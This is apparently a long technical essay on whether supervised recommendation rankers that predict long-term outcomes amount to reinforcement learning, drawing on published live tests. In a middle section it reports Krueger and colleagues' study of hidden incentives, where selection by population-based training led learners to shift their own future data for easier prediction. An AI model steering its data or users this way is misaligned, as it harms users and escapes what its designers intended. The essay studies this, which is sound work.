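The one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues differs from a supervised long-term-outcome ranker in how it estimates the old policy's action values. It bootstraps, as SARSA does, updating each estimate using the estimate for the next step. The ranker uses observed totals, as Monte Carlo methods do.

Some researchers still count this as reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines one-step methods as a single evaluation of the old policy followed by a single improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes HOFLON, a control method that fits a model to observed totals from past operation and picks the action with the highest prediction, while staying close to actions in the data. The paper classifies HOFLON as "a one-step offline RL method",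 although it uses neither bootstrapping nor repeated improvement. The paper also acknowledges the problem illustrated by W. HOFLON evaluates each action as though past practice will continue afterwards, so it doesn't optimize a sequence of new actions. But because it chooses again in each new state, it may combine good actions from different past runs and do better than any single run.

The usual argument for bootstrapping is that it can combine experience in this way during training, which researchers call stitching. Suppose the log contains a few people who watched a beginner's chess video, took a lesson on openings, and then stopped using the app. Thousands of others started with the lesson on openings and kept watching chess for months. Bootstrapping gives the beginner's video credit for leading to the lesson, and it estimates the lesson's value from everyone who reached it. Averaging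 the observed totals uses only the few people who watched the beginner's video, and they happened to stop.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch when their model generalizes across similar situations. A large neural network might learn from the other chess viewers that people who have just discovered chess tend to stay, and apply this to the beginner's video. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may matter less as models grow, so its absence is a weak reason to say that a ranker doesn't assign credit.

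*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that bootstrapping also accumulates errors, because any error in the estimate for the next state enters the target for the current one. Using longer stretches of logged behaviour reduces this problem but can make it unclear which policy the estimates describe. Labels that cover a long period raise a similar difficulty in recommendation. If a platform changes its rankers several times in 60 days, the 60-day total for a recommendation made on the first day reflects several policies, all of which may have been replaced by the time engineers use the label.

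Another family of methods, which *RvS* (2021) brings into a common framework, turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning by predicting the action from the outcome. The model learns which actions in a given state preceded good outcomes, and its user then asks for a good outcome. A long-term-outcome ranker instead predicts the outcome from the item, so the weaknesses of these methods don't necessarily carry over to it.

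Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the first kind of prediction can go badly wrong when chance plays a large part. Suppose item A always leads to nine visits, while item B leads to ten visits for one user in ten and none for the rest. A model asked for an action that leads to ten visits will choose B, because A has never led to ten. A ranker that predicts the average gives A a score of 9 and B a score of 1, so it correctly ranks A first. They also find that methods of the first kind generally can't stitch, even with unlimited data. The findings of Bortkiewicz and colleagues are more relevant to rankers, because they concern Monte Carlo methods more broadly.

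### Whether one supervised fit is reinforcement learning

Much of reinforcement learning works without a model of the future. SARSA and REINFORCE, for example, are "model-free", which means that they learn which actions lead to more reward without learning to predict the next state. So these rankers could still count as reinforcement learning even though they contain no model of the user's future. Their lack of exploration doesn't rule them out either, since offline reinforcement learning doesn't explore while it learns.

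A better objection is that the ranker is just a contextual bandit with a long reward window, because its reward is a week of clicks instead of a single click. This description is accurate for delayed feedback, such as the late confirmation of a coat sale, and mentioning reinforcement learning adds nothing there.

The bandit analogy is misleading when the consequence is delayed. W's payout depends on what the platform recommends next, whereas a slot machine's payout doesn't depend on which machines the gambler plays afterwards. If the platform follows up 90% of the time instead of 10%, W's payout rises from 1.20 to 2.00, although neither W nor the users have changed. An action value accounts for this because its definition includes the policy that acts afterwards, while a bandit model has no term for that policy. Engineers can still run bandit software on such a label, but they will then be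 estimating an action value.

The long window also counts the same click towards every recommendation before it, as Pinterest's label does within a session. The recommendations' click counts therefore add up to far more than the actual number of clicks, which looks like a poor way to assign credit.

The problem goes away if credit means the difference between an item's action value and the average value of what the incumbent would have shown, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage. Suppose the incumbent shows X and Y equally often, with the original totals of 1.30 and 1.60. The average is 1.45, so Y earns a credit of 0.15 and X a credit of −0.15. Clicks that would have happened anyway are in both totals, so they cancel out. Maystre and colleagues prove that when a policy changes slightly, the expected sum of these credits over a user's lifetime equals the change in long-term value,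 apart from a small error that shrinks faster than the policy change. Because the average is the same for every candidate shown to a given user, ranking by total gives the same order as ranking by credit, so a ranker that predicts totals implicitly assigns credit.

This holds only if the predictions are action values. With the heavy and light users above, the same calculation credits Y for having reached people who click a lot. So a ranker needs more than a label that extends over months to assign credit. Its engineers also need either randomized data or a state that includes whatever influenced the incumbent's choices, plus a live test to check the result, as Spotify had.

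The objection about planning is the hardest to answer, because a single fit can't reveal that W would be worth showing if the platform always followed up. But the first step of a reinforcement learning algorithm that works by policy improvement doesn't reveal this either. The algorithm has to evaluate the new policy and improve it again. The paper on HOFLON describes that method as one iteration of approximate policy iteration, and the description fits Spotify's ranker equally well. Such a ranker therefore meets the delayed-credit criterion on the problem reading but not on the algorithm reading.

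## What retraining and weight tuning add

A single fit to the log can't find the plan with W, because W improves the long-term outcome only with a follow-up that the incumbent rarely recommended. But engineers usually retrain the ranker on newer logs, and they keep changing the weights in the score formula and testing the changes on live users. Both practices can produce better policies than a single fit would.

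### A second round of training

After the first round, the ranker shows Y, but whenever W appears, the follow-up now comes next every time instead of one time in ten. This raises W's total in the new log from 1.20 to 2.10. If Y still totals 1.60, a second ranker trained on this log will choose W. The first ranker learned the second step of the plan, which made the first step worth choosing without anyone having to write a planning algorithm.

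Reinforcement learning researchers call this procedure policy iteration. Each round is one policy improvement step, and the improved policy produces the next log. If the number of states is finite and the estimates are exact, the process ends at the best possible policy. Using a new log for each round also avoids the shortage of relevant examples that Brandfonbrener and colleagues described when several improvement steps rely on the same log.

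Real retraining only approximates this. Above all, W has to keep appearing in the logs. If the first ranker shows Y to everyone, the second log has no rows for W, so nothing corrects the old estimate of 1.20. The platform can prevent this by showing some items at random.

Old rows can also slow the process. Suppose the old ranker showed W 1,000 times in the month before the change, and the new one shows it 100 times in the month after. If engineers pool the two months, they will find a follow-up after 200 of the 1,100 showings, or 18%, which puts W at 1.28 and leaves Y on top. If they use only the second month, W is at 2.10, but that estimate comes from just 100 rows of a noisy outcome.

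A new ranker can't learn from the effects of the previous policy until the label's horizon has passed. With a 60-day label like Spotify's, engineers can complete about six rounds a year of deploying a ranker and training the next one on its results. Retraining every day doesn't speed this up much, because the newest complete labels are still for recommendations made two months earlier.

### Retraining on immediate labels

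If the label is today's clicks, X gets 0.30, Y gets 0.20 and W gets 0.10. Recommending the follow-up doesn't change how many people click on W today, so W stays last no matter how often the engineers retrain.

Retraining still matters, because recommendations change how users behave, and the next ranker is trained on that behavior. Suppose a month of X bores users until they click on it only 0.15 times per showing. The next ranker will switch to Y because the boredom now shows in its training data, though no ranker predicted it. If users regain interest after a month without X, a later ranker will switch back.

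Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), and retraining repeats one step:

next model = the model with the smallest average error on D(current model)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show with an example about biased coins that the two can differ.

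The same arithmetic applies to a feed. Suppose 70% of the people who lean towards chess would click on a chess video if the ranker had no effect on them. When the predicted rate is above 50%, the platform shows them more chess, which adds a quarter of the excess to the original 70%. The first model predicts 70%, so using it raises the true rate by a quarter of 20 points, to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, and the rate rises to 76.25%. The process settles at a stable point of about 76.7%, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

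The smallest error comes from predicting 90%. The rate then rises to 80%, so the prediction is ten points too high, but people who click 80% of the time are easier to predict than people who click 76.7% of the time. The average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. (People who lean away from chess change in the opposite direction, with the same errors.)

This bears on Russell's claim that feed algorithms make people more predictable. A ranker that predicted 90% would be doing what he describes. Retraining doesn't produce such a ranker, because each fit takes the people in its log as given and would correct the 90% to 80%. But retraining still changes people, who end up clicking on chess 76.7% of the time instead of 70%, although nothing in the training rewarded the change.

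Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate these two routes to a small error:

error once in use = error on today's users + change in that error because the model changes the users

They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". Ordinary retraining targets only the first term. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem, but retraining on immediate labels doesn't solve that problem.

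Retraining may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge, as in the switching between X and Y, where a slight change in two predictions changes what everybody sees. If the conditions hold, every stable point is close to an optimum, so steering would gain little accuracy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that under strong feedback a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. Its guarantees are for mixtures of models instead.

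A ranker trained on long-term totals can also reach a stable point, and a more valuable one. If every item keeps appearing in every state, a ranker whose predictions stay correct after it is deployed has found the best policy, since any better choice would show up in the log as a higher total. But if W never appears, the ranker can be stable while ranking Y first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

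### Hidden incentives

Retraining doesn't reward steering as long as each fit is scored only on its own log. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when a second process chooses among the learners. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

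In the first of two very simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both is the most accurate choice at each step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. A learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy now for an easier problem later.

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current move, while cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. The agent uses a discount factor of 0, so it should defect.

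Plain gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 passed the second. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each inner learner still optimized only for the current step, but those that happened to make their own later steps easier scored better and were copied.

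Agents also cooperated when REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop, as long as the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that it was picking up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now benefiting from it.

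To check this, they used Q-learning, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. If the agent's last move is equally likely to have been cooperation or defection, defecting averages 0 points and cooperating averages −0.5. But if the agent nearly always repeats its last move, most defections in the log follow a defection and score −0.5, while most cooperations follow a cooperation and score 0, so cooperating looks at least as good as defecting. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

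This is the same kind of confounding as with the heavy and light users, except that the missing variable is the agent's own past behavior. A click-trained ranker could make the same mistake. Suppose it has shown some people chess videos for months and they have grown fond of chess. If the model's inputs don't include that history, it attributes the high click rate to the videos themselves instead of the earlier recommendations. Rankers usually take in a user's history, which should reduce the problem.

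The team also built a toy news recommender. When it shows a user an article, users of that type become more interested in the topic, and they come back more or less often depending on how much they already liked it. A small neural network predicts clicks. The team trained it with and without population-based training, which runs 20 copies and selects for accuracy. Over 20 trials, accuracy improved faster with population-based training. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

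The outer loop increased drift, but only for fairly accurate recommenders. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it. Drift alone proves nothing, since the team programmed recommendations to change people.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it caused. This brought behavior in both simple tests back to nearly normal, though with ten learners and one-step intervals the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news recommender.

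A platform's launch process resembles the outer loop. Teams test several versions on live users, keep the one with the best results and start the next round from it. But they compare a handful of versions over weeks, whereas the failures were most common with large populations and short intervals. Population-based training also copies the winner's learned parameters, while a platform may keep only the new design or weights and retrain the rest. So the toy results show that selection can bring out an incentive hidden from the model, but not how strongly it would do so in a real feed.

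The equivalent of context swapping here would be to move users to a different version every day, so that no version would gain from having changed them. But the platform then couldn't measure retention, which is usually what it wants to know. When a platform tunes for retention, the incentive to affect later behavior is explicit, because later behavior is the stated objective.

### People who leave the log

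A feed can also change its data by driving people away. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that new users keep joining and existing users keep leaving. Each ranker eventually produces its own steady mix of users. Engineers have to train a new ranker on the mix the old one produced, which generally differs from the mix the new one will eventually produce.

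Suppose half of a service's new users want recipes and half want football, and the ranker is bad at ranking recipes. The recipe users leave sooner, so after a year they might supply only a tenth of the training data. Mistakes about recipes would then count for little in training, and the next ranker may serve the remaining recipe users even worse. The click rate can rise throughout, because the people who seldom click are leaving.

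A long-term label helps if the engineers keep the rows from people who left. Someone who quits after three bad recipes contributes three rows with low totals, and the ranker can learn from them. But a training set limited to people who stayed active for all 60 days omits the clearest failures. Ma leaves open how much harm this bias does and how to correct it.

### Weights as a policy

This training does not set the weights in the score formula. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, report that employees usually set them using live tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Changing the weights changes how items are ranked from the same predictions, so each set of weights is a policy. Choosing weights by testing their effect on retention with live users is therefore a search over policies, with perhaps ten or twenty numbers to adjust and a delayed objective.

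*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) treats tuning the "value model" of Facebook's News Feed as policy search. The value model is Facebook's name for its score formula and the rules that go with it. One suggested objective is to maximize a measure of meaningful interactions without harming certain other outcomes. Each candidate policy needs its own live test, which can require millions of samples because the effects are so small compared with the noise.

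They used Bayesian optimization to limit the number of tests. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how well untried weights would do and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests weights with good predicted results or high uncertainty.

They also built a lightweight simulator that replays old sessions with new weights and uses the existing models to predict how people would react. It tended to overestimate effects and couldn't model what people would do in later sessions, but its errors were consistent enough for the statistical model to learn how simulated results relate to live ones.

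In one search, the team adjusted 13 parameters under three constraints, using 160 simulated tests and 40 live ones. Most of the first 20 live policies broke a constraint, and none of the others beat the existing weights, which engineers had tuned by hand. The method chose the next 20, and some of these were significantly better. Four other searches over 10 to 20 parameters also succeeded, each using 40 to 50 live tests.

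ShareChat, an Indian social media company, tried a different method. Its engineers had first looked for the weights whose combined score correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live tests. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe the replacement in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*. For three weeks, they gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights on nine predicted behaviors, and estimated from this one log how any other weights would have done:

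estimated value of new weights = average over users of [ π(a) / π₀(a) ] × r

Here a is the set of weights a user got and r is that user's outcome. π₀(a) is how likely the experiment was to pick those weights, and π(a) is how likely the new policy would be to do so. Users count for more if their weights were close to the ones being considered, so one experiment can replace many.

Retention was too noisy to use directly. The estimates for retained users were compatible with increases of up to 300%, which no change to a feed could cause. Jeunen and colleagues therefore used a substitute reward, built from past live tests to detect real differences and get their direction right. The resulting weights raised this reward in a two-week test on 6.4 million users. Time spent and retention also rose significantly on a second short-video platform. The team measured retention by whether people used the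 app the next day, so the objective was less distant than "long-term" suggests.

Current practice looks similar. Wang and colleagues report that Pinterest searches for weights with a tool called HyperOPT, separately from training the ranker. The engineers try to improve measures related to retention without changing immediate engagement. Because the search is separate, they can add a new prediction or impose a limit on the product without changing how the ranker learns. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues at Meta, 2025) still lists ranking policies among the things that companies tune by live tests, and notes that decision-makers are generally interested in the long-term effects.

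Weights don't have to serve retention. Milli and colleagues ask which weights would best show people what they would value on reflection. In their model, the answer for each behavior is proportional to

how much more often people do it with the better item / variance of the prediction

Suppose the gap is 0.4 for likes and 0.1 for clicks, but the variance is 0.20 for likes and 0.02 for clicks, because clicks are far more common and easier to predict. Likes then get a weight of 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 and clicks get a weight of 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, even though a like is better evidence of what the person values. When Milli and colleagues applied the formula to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, the weights delivered more value to users than weights that ignored the variance. They also reduced misinformation, although the formula has no term for it. A search for the weights that maximize retention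 would find these weights only if people came back for the things they value on reflection.

### What each loop can find

A live test of weights can find the plan with W in one step. Suppose one weight controls how strongly the feed favors items that continue a recent interest, and a high setting makes the feed show W and then the follow-up. Users with the high setting average 2.10 clicks, more than users with the old setting. The test finds this even though the incumbent rarely showed the follow-up after W, because the test group sees both.

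Credit assignment is also straightforward, because the platform assigns people to groups at random and keeps them there. The platform doesn't have to work out which of several hundred recommendations brought a person back.

However, the team learns very little from each test. Forty tests give forty noisy values of each outcome, which is enough to adjust a dozen weights but far too little to set the millions of parameters inside a ranker. Even a few weights can be combined in many ways. If engineers choose values for eight weights uniformly at random, all eight fall within the middle 80% of their ranges only about one time in six, so most draws have at least one weight near an end of its range. And if W helps only people who have just taken up chess, there may be no setting of the weights that singles them out.

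A ranker trained on long-term totals can single them out, because each row in its log has its own label and description of the user. It can learn thousands of such exceptions at once. But its credit assignment is noisier and open to confounding. It may also need several rounds to find a plan like the one with W, or may never find it.

Most platforms both retrain their models and tune the weights. A click-trained ranker's models may predict nothing beyond the next few seconds, but if a team sets the weights by their effect on retention, the feed will favor whichever immediate reactions tend to bring people back. Letham and Bakshy present their method as a way to solve "reinforcement learning-type problems". Tuning assigns credit to the weights for effects that occur through later states, but not to individual recommendations.

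How much later depends on the length of the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes two ways early results mislead. People may react strongly to a feature because it is new and then lose interest (the novelty effect), or need time to benefit from it (the primacy effect).

The mix of users can also mislead, as Ma shows with a simulation. A new ranker raises the quality of recommendations from 0.25 to 0.44 for a poorly served group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for a well-served group that makes up three-quarters of users. In the first period, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so a team would launch the ranker. But the poorly served group soon stops growing, while the larger group keeps shrinking. From about the seventh period, the service has fewer users than before, and it ends up about 3.5% smaller,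 with an average quality of 0.611. The model is simple and its numbers are invented, but Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned pins went wrong in a similar way.

Live tests also miss most of how publishers respond to new weights. When a platform tests the weights on a small share of its traffic, publishers have almost no reason to change their content. They adapt after the weights launch for everyone, and by then there is no comparison group whose content stayed the same. In the model of Milli and colleagues, this adaptation does not harm users, because two competing producers put equal effort into gaming the score and the better item still tends to win. But the model also assumes that this effort leaves the value of the content unchanged, and the Polish party that blamed Facebook's algorithm for its more negative posts described a change in the content itself.

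## Live tests against reinforcement learning

Supervised rankers can pick up long-term effects from their labels, from retraining, and from the way engineers tune the weights. If they still miss many of these effects, a platform that switches to full reinforcement learning should improve noticeably. Several companies have tried this on live users and report gains from 0.02% to almost 40%, depending on what they measured.

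A gain is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. In the example with X, Y and W, a reinforcement learning system that finds the plan with W gets 2.10 clicks, compared with 1.30 for a click-trained ranker that shows X. But a supervised ranker trained on totals would show Y and get 1.60, which reduces the gain from reinforcement learning from 0.80 clicks to 0.50.

### Sessions of recommended music

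*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) uses a public log of five billion interactions with a music service. Its model is a two-tower network for gathering candidates. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. Each track earns 1 point if the listener likes it, plus up to 0.1 depending on how much of it they play.

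The team trained the network in three ways, with the same data and computing time. One version learned to predict the next recommended track in the log, in effect imitating the old recommender. Another learned only from tracks that people liked or played to the end. The third used REINFORCE to maximize the points in the rest of the session, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9.

Reinforcement learning did slightly worse on the usual test for such models. When a listener had liked or finished a track, REINFORCE included it in its top 100 candidates 31.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the version trained on such tracks. But this test favors models that agree with what the old system chose to play. To estimate how many points each version would earn per session, the team simulated sessions with a model of listeners' reactions, reweighted the logged sessions (as ShareChat did to compare formula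 weights), and combined the two methods.

| Training | Simulated | Reweighted log | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 0.5279 | 1.3065 | 0.6046 |
| Next liked or finished track | 0.5384 | 1.3317 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE | 0.5395 | 1.4677 | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.5315 | 1.2900 | 0.6130 |

REINFORCE beats the better supervised version by 0.2%, 10% or 2%, depending on the estimation method. The 10% estimate, which comes from reweighting, is the least believable because the reweighted totals are more than twice the 0.5855 points that real sessions averaged. The combined estimates are closest to that average.

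The correction in the last row accounts for the log coming from another recommender. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the new policy's probability of choosing the logged track divided by the old policy's, the same kind of factor as in ShareChat's estimates. An earlier system at YouTube used this factor for the current item only. Matveev and colleagues also multiply in the factors for up to nine tracks after the current one.

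The extra factors matter for plans like the one with W. With a single factor, the credit for W depends on how often the old system recommended the follow-up, as it does for a supervised ranker trained on totals. With more factors, sessions that include the follow-up count for more if the new policy would recommend it. The single-factor version scored 0.6250 on the combined estimate, achieving about half of the full method's gain over the better supervised version. The remaining gain, about 0.9%, roughly measures what a supervised ranker trained on session totals would miss.

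Without the correction, the update is the same as in supervised learning with each track weighted by the points that followed it. This version did worse than the one trained on liked or finished tracks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that shows how this can happen. Ten items earn from 1 to 10 points, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. The uncorrected learner prefers items in proportion to their points multiplied by how often the old system showed them, so it favors the items in the middle. The correction lets it find the best item. A ranker that predicts the points per showing avoids this particular problem, because a rarely shown item can still have a high average.

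REINFORCE also lost its advantage when the team let every version look ahead when choosing a track. The system simulated several continuations of up to eight tracks and recommended the first track of the best one. The version trained on liked or finished tracks then scored slightly higher than REINFORCE. However, the same model of listeners both selected the tracks and scored the results, so this isn't independent evidence that listeners would be happier. The team has not tested any of these versions on live users.

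### Recent tests at Pinterest and Netflix

Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), engineers at Pinterest, ran a live test in *RecoMind*. They turned an existing supervised ranker for a video feed into a simulator. Given a user's recent history and a video, it predicts whether the user will watch, save or hide the video, or leave. The team then used Q-learning to train a copy of the ranker on simulated sessions, with the predicted probability of a save as the reward. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.75, a save ten videos later counts for about 6% of its full value.

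In the test on 40 million users, people watched 8.85% more videos and saved 3.69% more. Watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%. These are very large effects for a feed.

The control was weak, though, because it ranked videos only by the predicted probability of a save. Ben Ayed and colleagues chose it to match the reward, but the feeds described earlier combine many predictions. A user who leaves can't save anything else, so Q-learning could score a video higher for keeping people watching, which the control couldn't do. A score formula with a term for watching, or Pinterest's own deeper-session label, might have produced much of the same gain. The test also measured only what happened within sessions, so it doesn't show whether people came back more often.

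Netflix has come closer to the comparison that matters here, but published few details. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a ranker built on a large language model. It reads a member's viewing history as text and scores every title in the catalog. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

average over the log of − w × log P( title | history )

Here the title is one the member later engaged with, and w is a weight from separate reward models. The weight is higher for kinds of engagement that tend to precede members returning, exploring more of the catalog or staying active. The label records only what the member chose, so all the long-term information is in the weight. A title's score therefore reflects both how often people chose it and how valuable the choice was, as with uncorrected REINFORCE.

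The team also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train language models. It generates several answers, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. Preliminary experiments showed "additional gains" over supervised training, but Li and colleagues give no figures and don't say whether the supervised model in that comparison used the long-term weights. They kept the weighted loss because it was simpler and more stable, and training with it took much less compute.

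It is also unclear whether GRPO optimized over a longer horizon. Matveev and colleagues point out that some deployed recommenders use reinforcement learning only to make the model agree with an existing ranker's scores. If Netflix's reward models scored each title immediately, GRPO would have had no later states to pass credit through. Netflix's live test doesn't answer this question because it compared the supervised version of GenRec with the older production ranker. The test covered about 10% of traffic for four weeks, and the main metric rose by 0.006%.

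### Earlier systems at YouTube and Facebook

In 2019, Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ, a SARSA system, on the YouTube home page. SlateQ values a whole list ("slate") of videos by adding up the values of the individual items. The control scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. SlateQ replaced only that prediction, using an estimate of engagement over later visits, up to a fixed number of days. The network and its inputs stayed the same, so the test isolates the effect of a longer horizon unusually well. Over three weeks, engagement was consistently and significantly higher with SlateQ than with the control, although the size of the gain appears only in a chart.

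SARSA and a supervised ranker trained on observed total rewards estimate the same action values, so the YouTube test is better evidence about whether looking ahead helps than about whether it requires reinforcement learning.

Ie and colleagues compared one improvement step with full optimization only in simulations. In one simulation, users look down a list from the top, which isn't how the algorithms assume they choose. Total engagement was 163.6 with a ranker of immediate engagement, 166.8 with SARSA and 167.6 with the best version of Q-learning. SARSA's single step therefore achieved 80% of the gain that the best Q-learning version made over the immediate-engagement ranker. A simpler version of Q-learning got 166.5, slightly less than SARSA, because it had optimized more heavily for the wrong model of how people choose.

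YouTube's other system from that period used REINFORCE. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the system's live tests changed watch time by less than 1%. Each test compared the system with its previous version. The first change added the correction for the old policy, and the second adapted that correction to lists of several videos. The control already used a policy gradient, so the results don't measure the gain over supervised ranking.

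Facebook's notification system, which came up in the forum debate about Russell, did replace a supervised one. *Horizon* (2018) explains that Facebook used to score notifications using predicted clicks and interactions, and chose which to send based on those scores. The new system used a form of Q-learning to estimate the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent it if the value of sending was higher by a large enough margin. The reward was activity on Facebook minus a penalty for each notification sent.

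At first the new policy, trained on data from the old system, did no better than the control. It began to outperform the control as Facebook retrained it daily on data from its own decisions. *Horizon* attributes the weak start to errors in the estimated value of actions that were rare in the old data. This is live evidence that stopping after one fit can limit a policy's performance, and it conflicts with the benchmark results in which one step did best.

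*Horizon* describes the final improvement as "significant" but gives no percentage. Facebook's new system also changed two things at once. It used reinforcement learning, and it accounted for what people would have done without a notification, while the old formula only predicted their reactions to one. LinkedIn's survival model makes that comparison with supervised learning, so some of Facebook's gain may not have required reinforcement learning.

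### Kuaishou's retention system

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, set out to shorten the time between visits to Kuaishou. Their system leaves the supervised predictions as they are and chooses the weights in the score formula. At each request, it picks eight weights to suit the user's profile and recent behavior. Its objective is

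T₁ + γ T₂ + γ² T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time the user stays away after the current session, T₂ the time after the next one, and so on. The algorithm tries to make this sum small, with a γ of 0.95. There is no discount within a session, so an early recommendation can get as much credit for a quick revisit as the last one.

The control used weights found by a standard automated search, so the test is a comparison with the kind of tuning described in the last section, not with a click-trained ranker alone. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then jumped, so a test lasting a few weeks would have found much less. Some of the gain may come from fitting the weights to each user, which a search for one good set of weights doesn't do.

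A simulator gives some idea of how much the longer horizon helps. A basic version of the algorithm that considered only the time until the next session brought users back after 2.001 days on average. When it also counted later sessions, this fell 2%, to 1.961 days. The full system, which adds several techniques for dealing with noisy and late rewards, reached 1.892 days, so those techniques helped more than the longer horizon did.

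### Horizons and baselines compared

Kuaishou has also used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to estimate how a recommendation affects later interactions between a user and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses this estimate to adjust the ordinary ranking score.

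| System | How far ahead it looks | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music sessions, Matveev and colleagues | Rest of the session | Predicting the next liked or finished track | +2% estimated reward, offline |
| RecoMind, Ben Ayed and colleagues | Rest of the session | Predicted saves | +3.69% saves, +15.81% longer watches |
| GRPO at Netflix, Li and colleagues | Not stated | Supervised training | Gains without figures, not tested live |
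| SlateQ, Ie and colleagues | Later visits, up to a limit | Predicted immediate engagement | Higher engagement, shown in a chart |
| REINFORCE at YouTube | Later rewards | Its own earlier versions | Under 1% change in watch time |
| Notifications, *Horizon* | Later activity | Predicted clicks and interactions | "Significant" gain |
| Retention at Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Many sessions | Automated weight search | +0.063% seven-day retention |
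| Users and creators at Kuaishou, Li and colleagues | Repeated contacts with one creator | Ordinary ranking model | +0.021% weekly retention |

None of the live tests in the table compares reinforcement learning with a supervised ranker trained to predict the same long-term outcome. The closest evidence, from offline estimates and simulations, such as the 0.9% for longer corrections in music sessions, suggests that the supervised ranker misses fairly little.

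Simulator results can be badly wrong. In a simulator, the user-creator system achieved more than six times the watch time of the ordinary ranking model, but on Kuaishou's live feed it raised watch time by only 0.131%. This simulator exaggerated the benefit of reinforcement learning, but another could just as well understate it, for example by leaving out slow changes in what people like.

### Why the gap can look small or large

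The size of the gain depends heavily on the metric. A ranker has a lot of influence over whether someone watches another video in the next minute and very little over whether they open the app next week. So a system that looks ahead only to the end of the session can show double-digit percentage gains, while one that looks ahead for months shows gains of hundredths of a percent. The user-creator system's own results varied this widely between two feeds. On a live-streaming feed, where it targeted follows and paid gifts, revenue rose by 38.64%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. On the short-video feed, weekly retention rose by 0.021%.

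A short horizon also leaves less later value for the supervised ranker to miss. If a session ends after five videos, most of a recommendation's value is in the immediate reaction. The objective excludes benefits that take weeks to appear, so even a very good algorithm won't optimize for them.

Longer horizons bring more noise for reinforcement learning too. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) notes that designers often use immediate engagement as the reward because they can't tell how much one recommendation contributed to a later visit. The reinforcement learning system and the supervised ranker may then optimize similar proxies. Kuaishou's survey-trained ranker, which ignores later states, raised seven-day retention by about 0.04% in a week, not far from the 0.063% that the reinforcement learning system for retention reached after 100 days. The two had different baselines, so the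 figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a very large gap.

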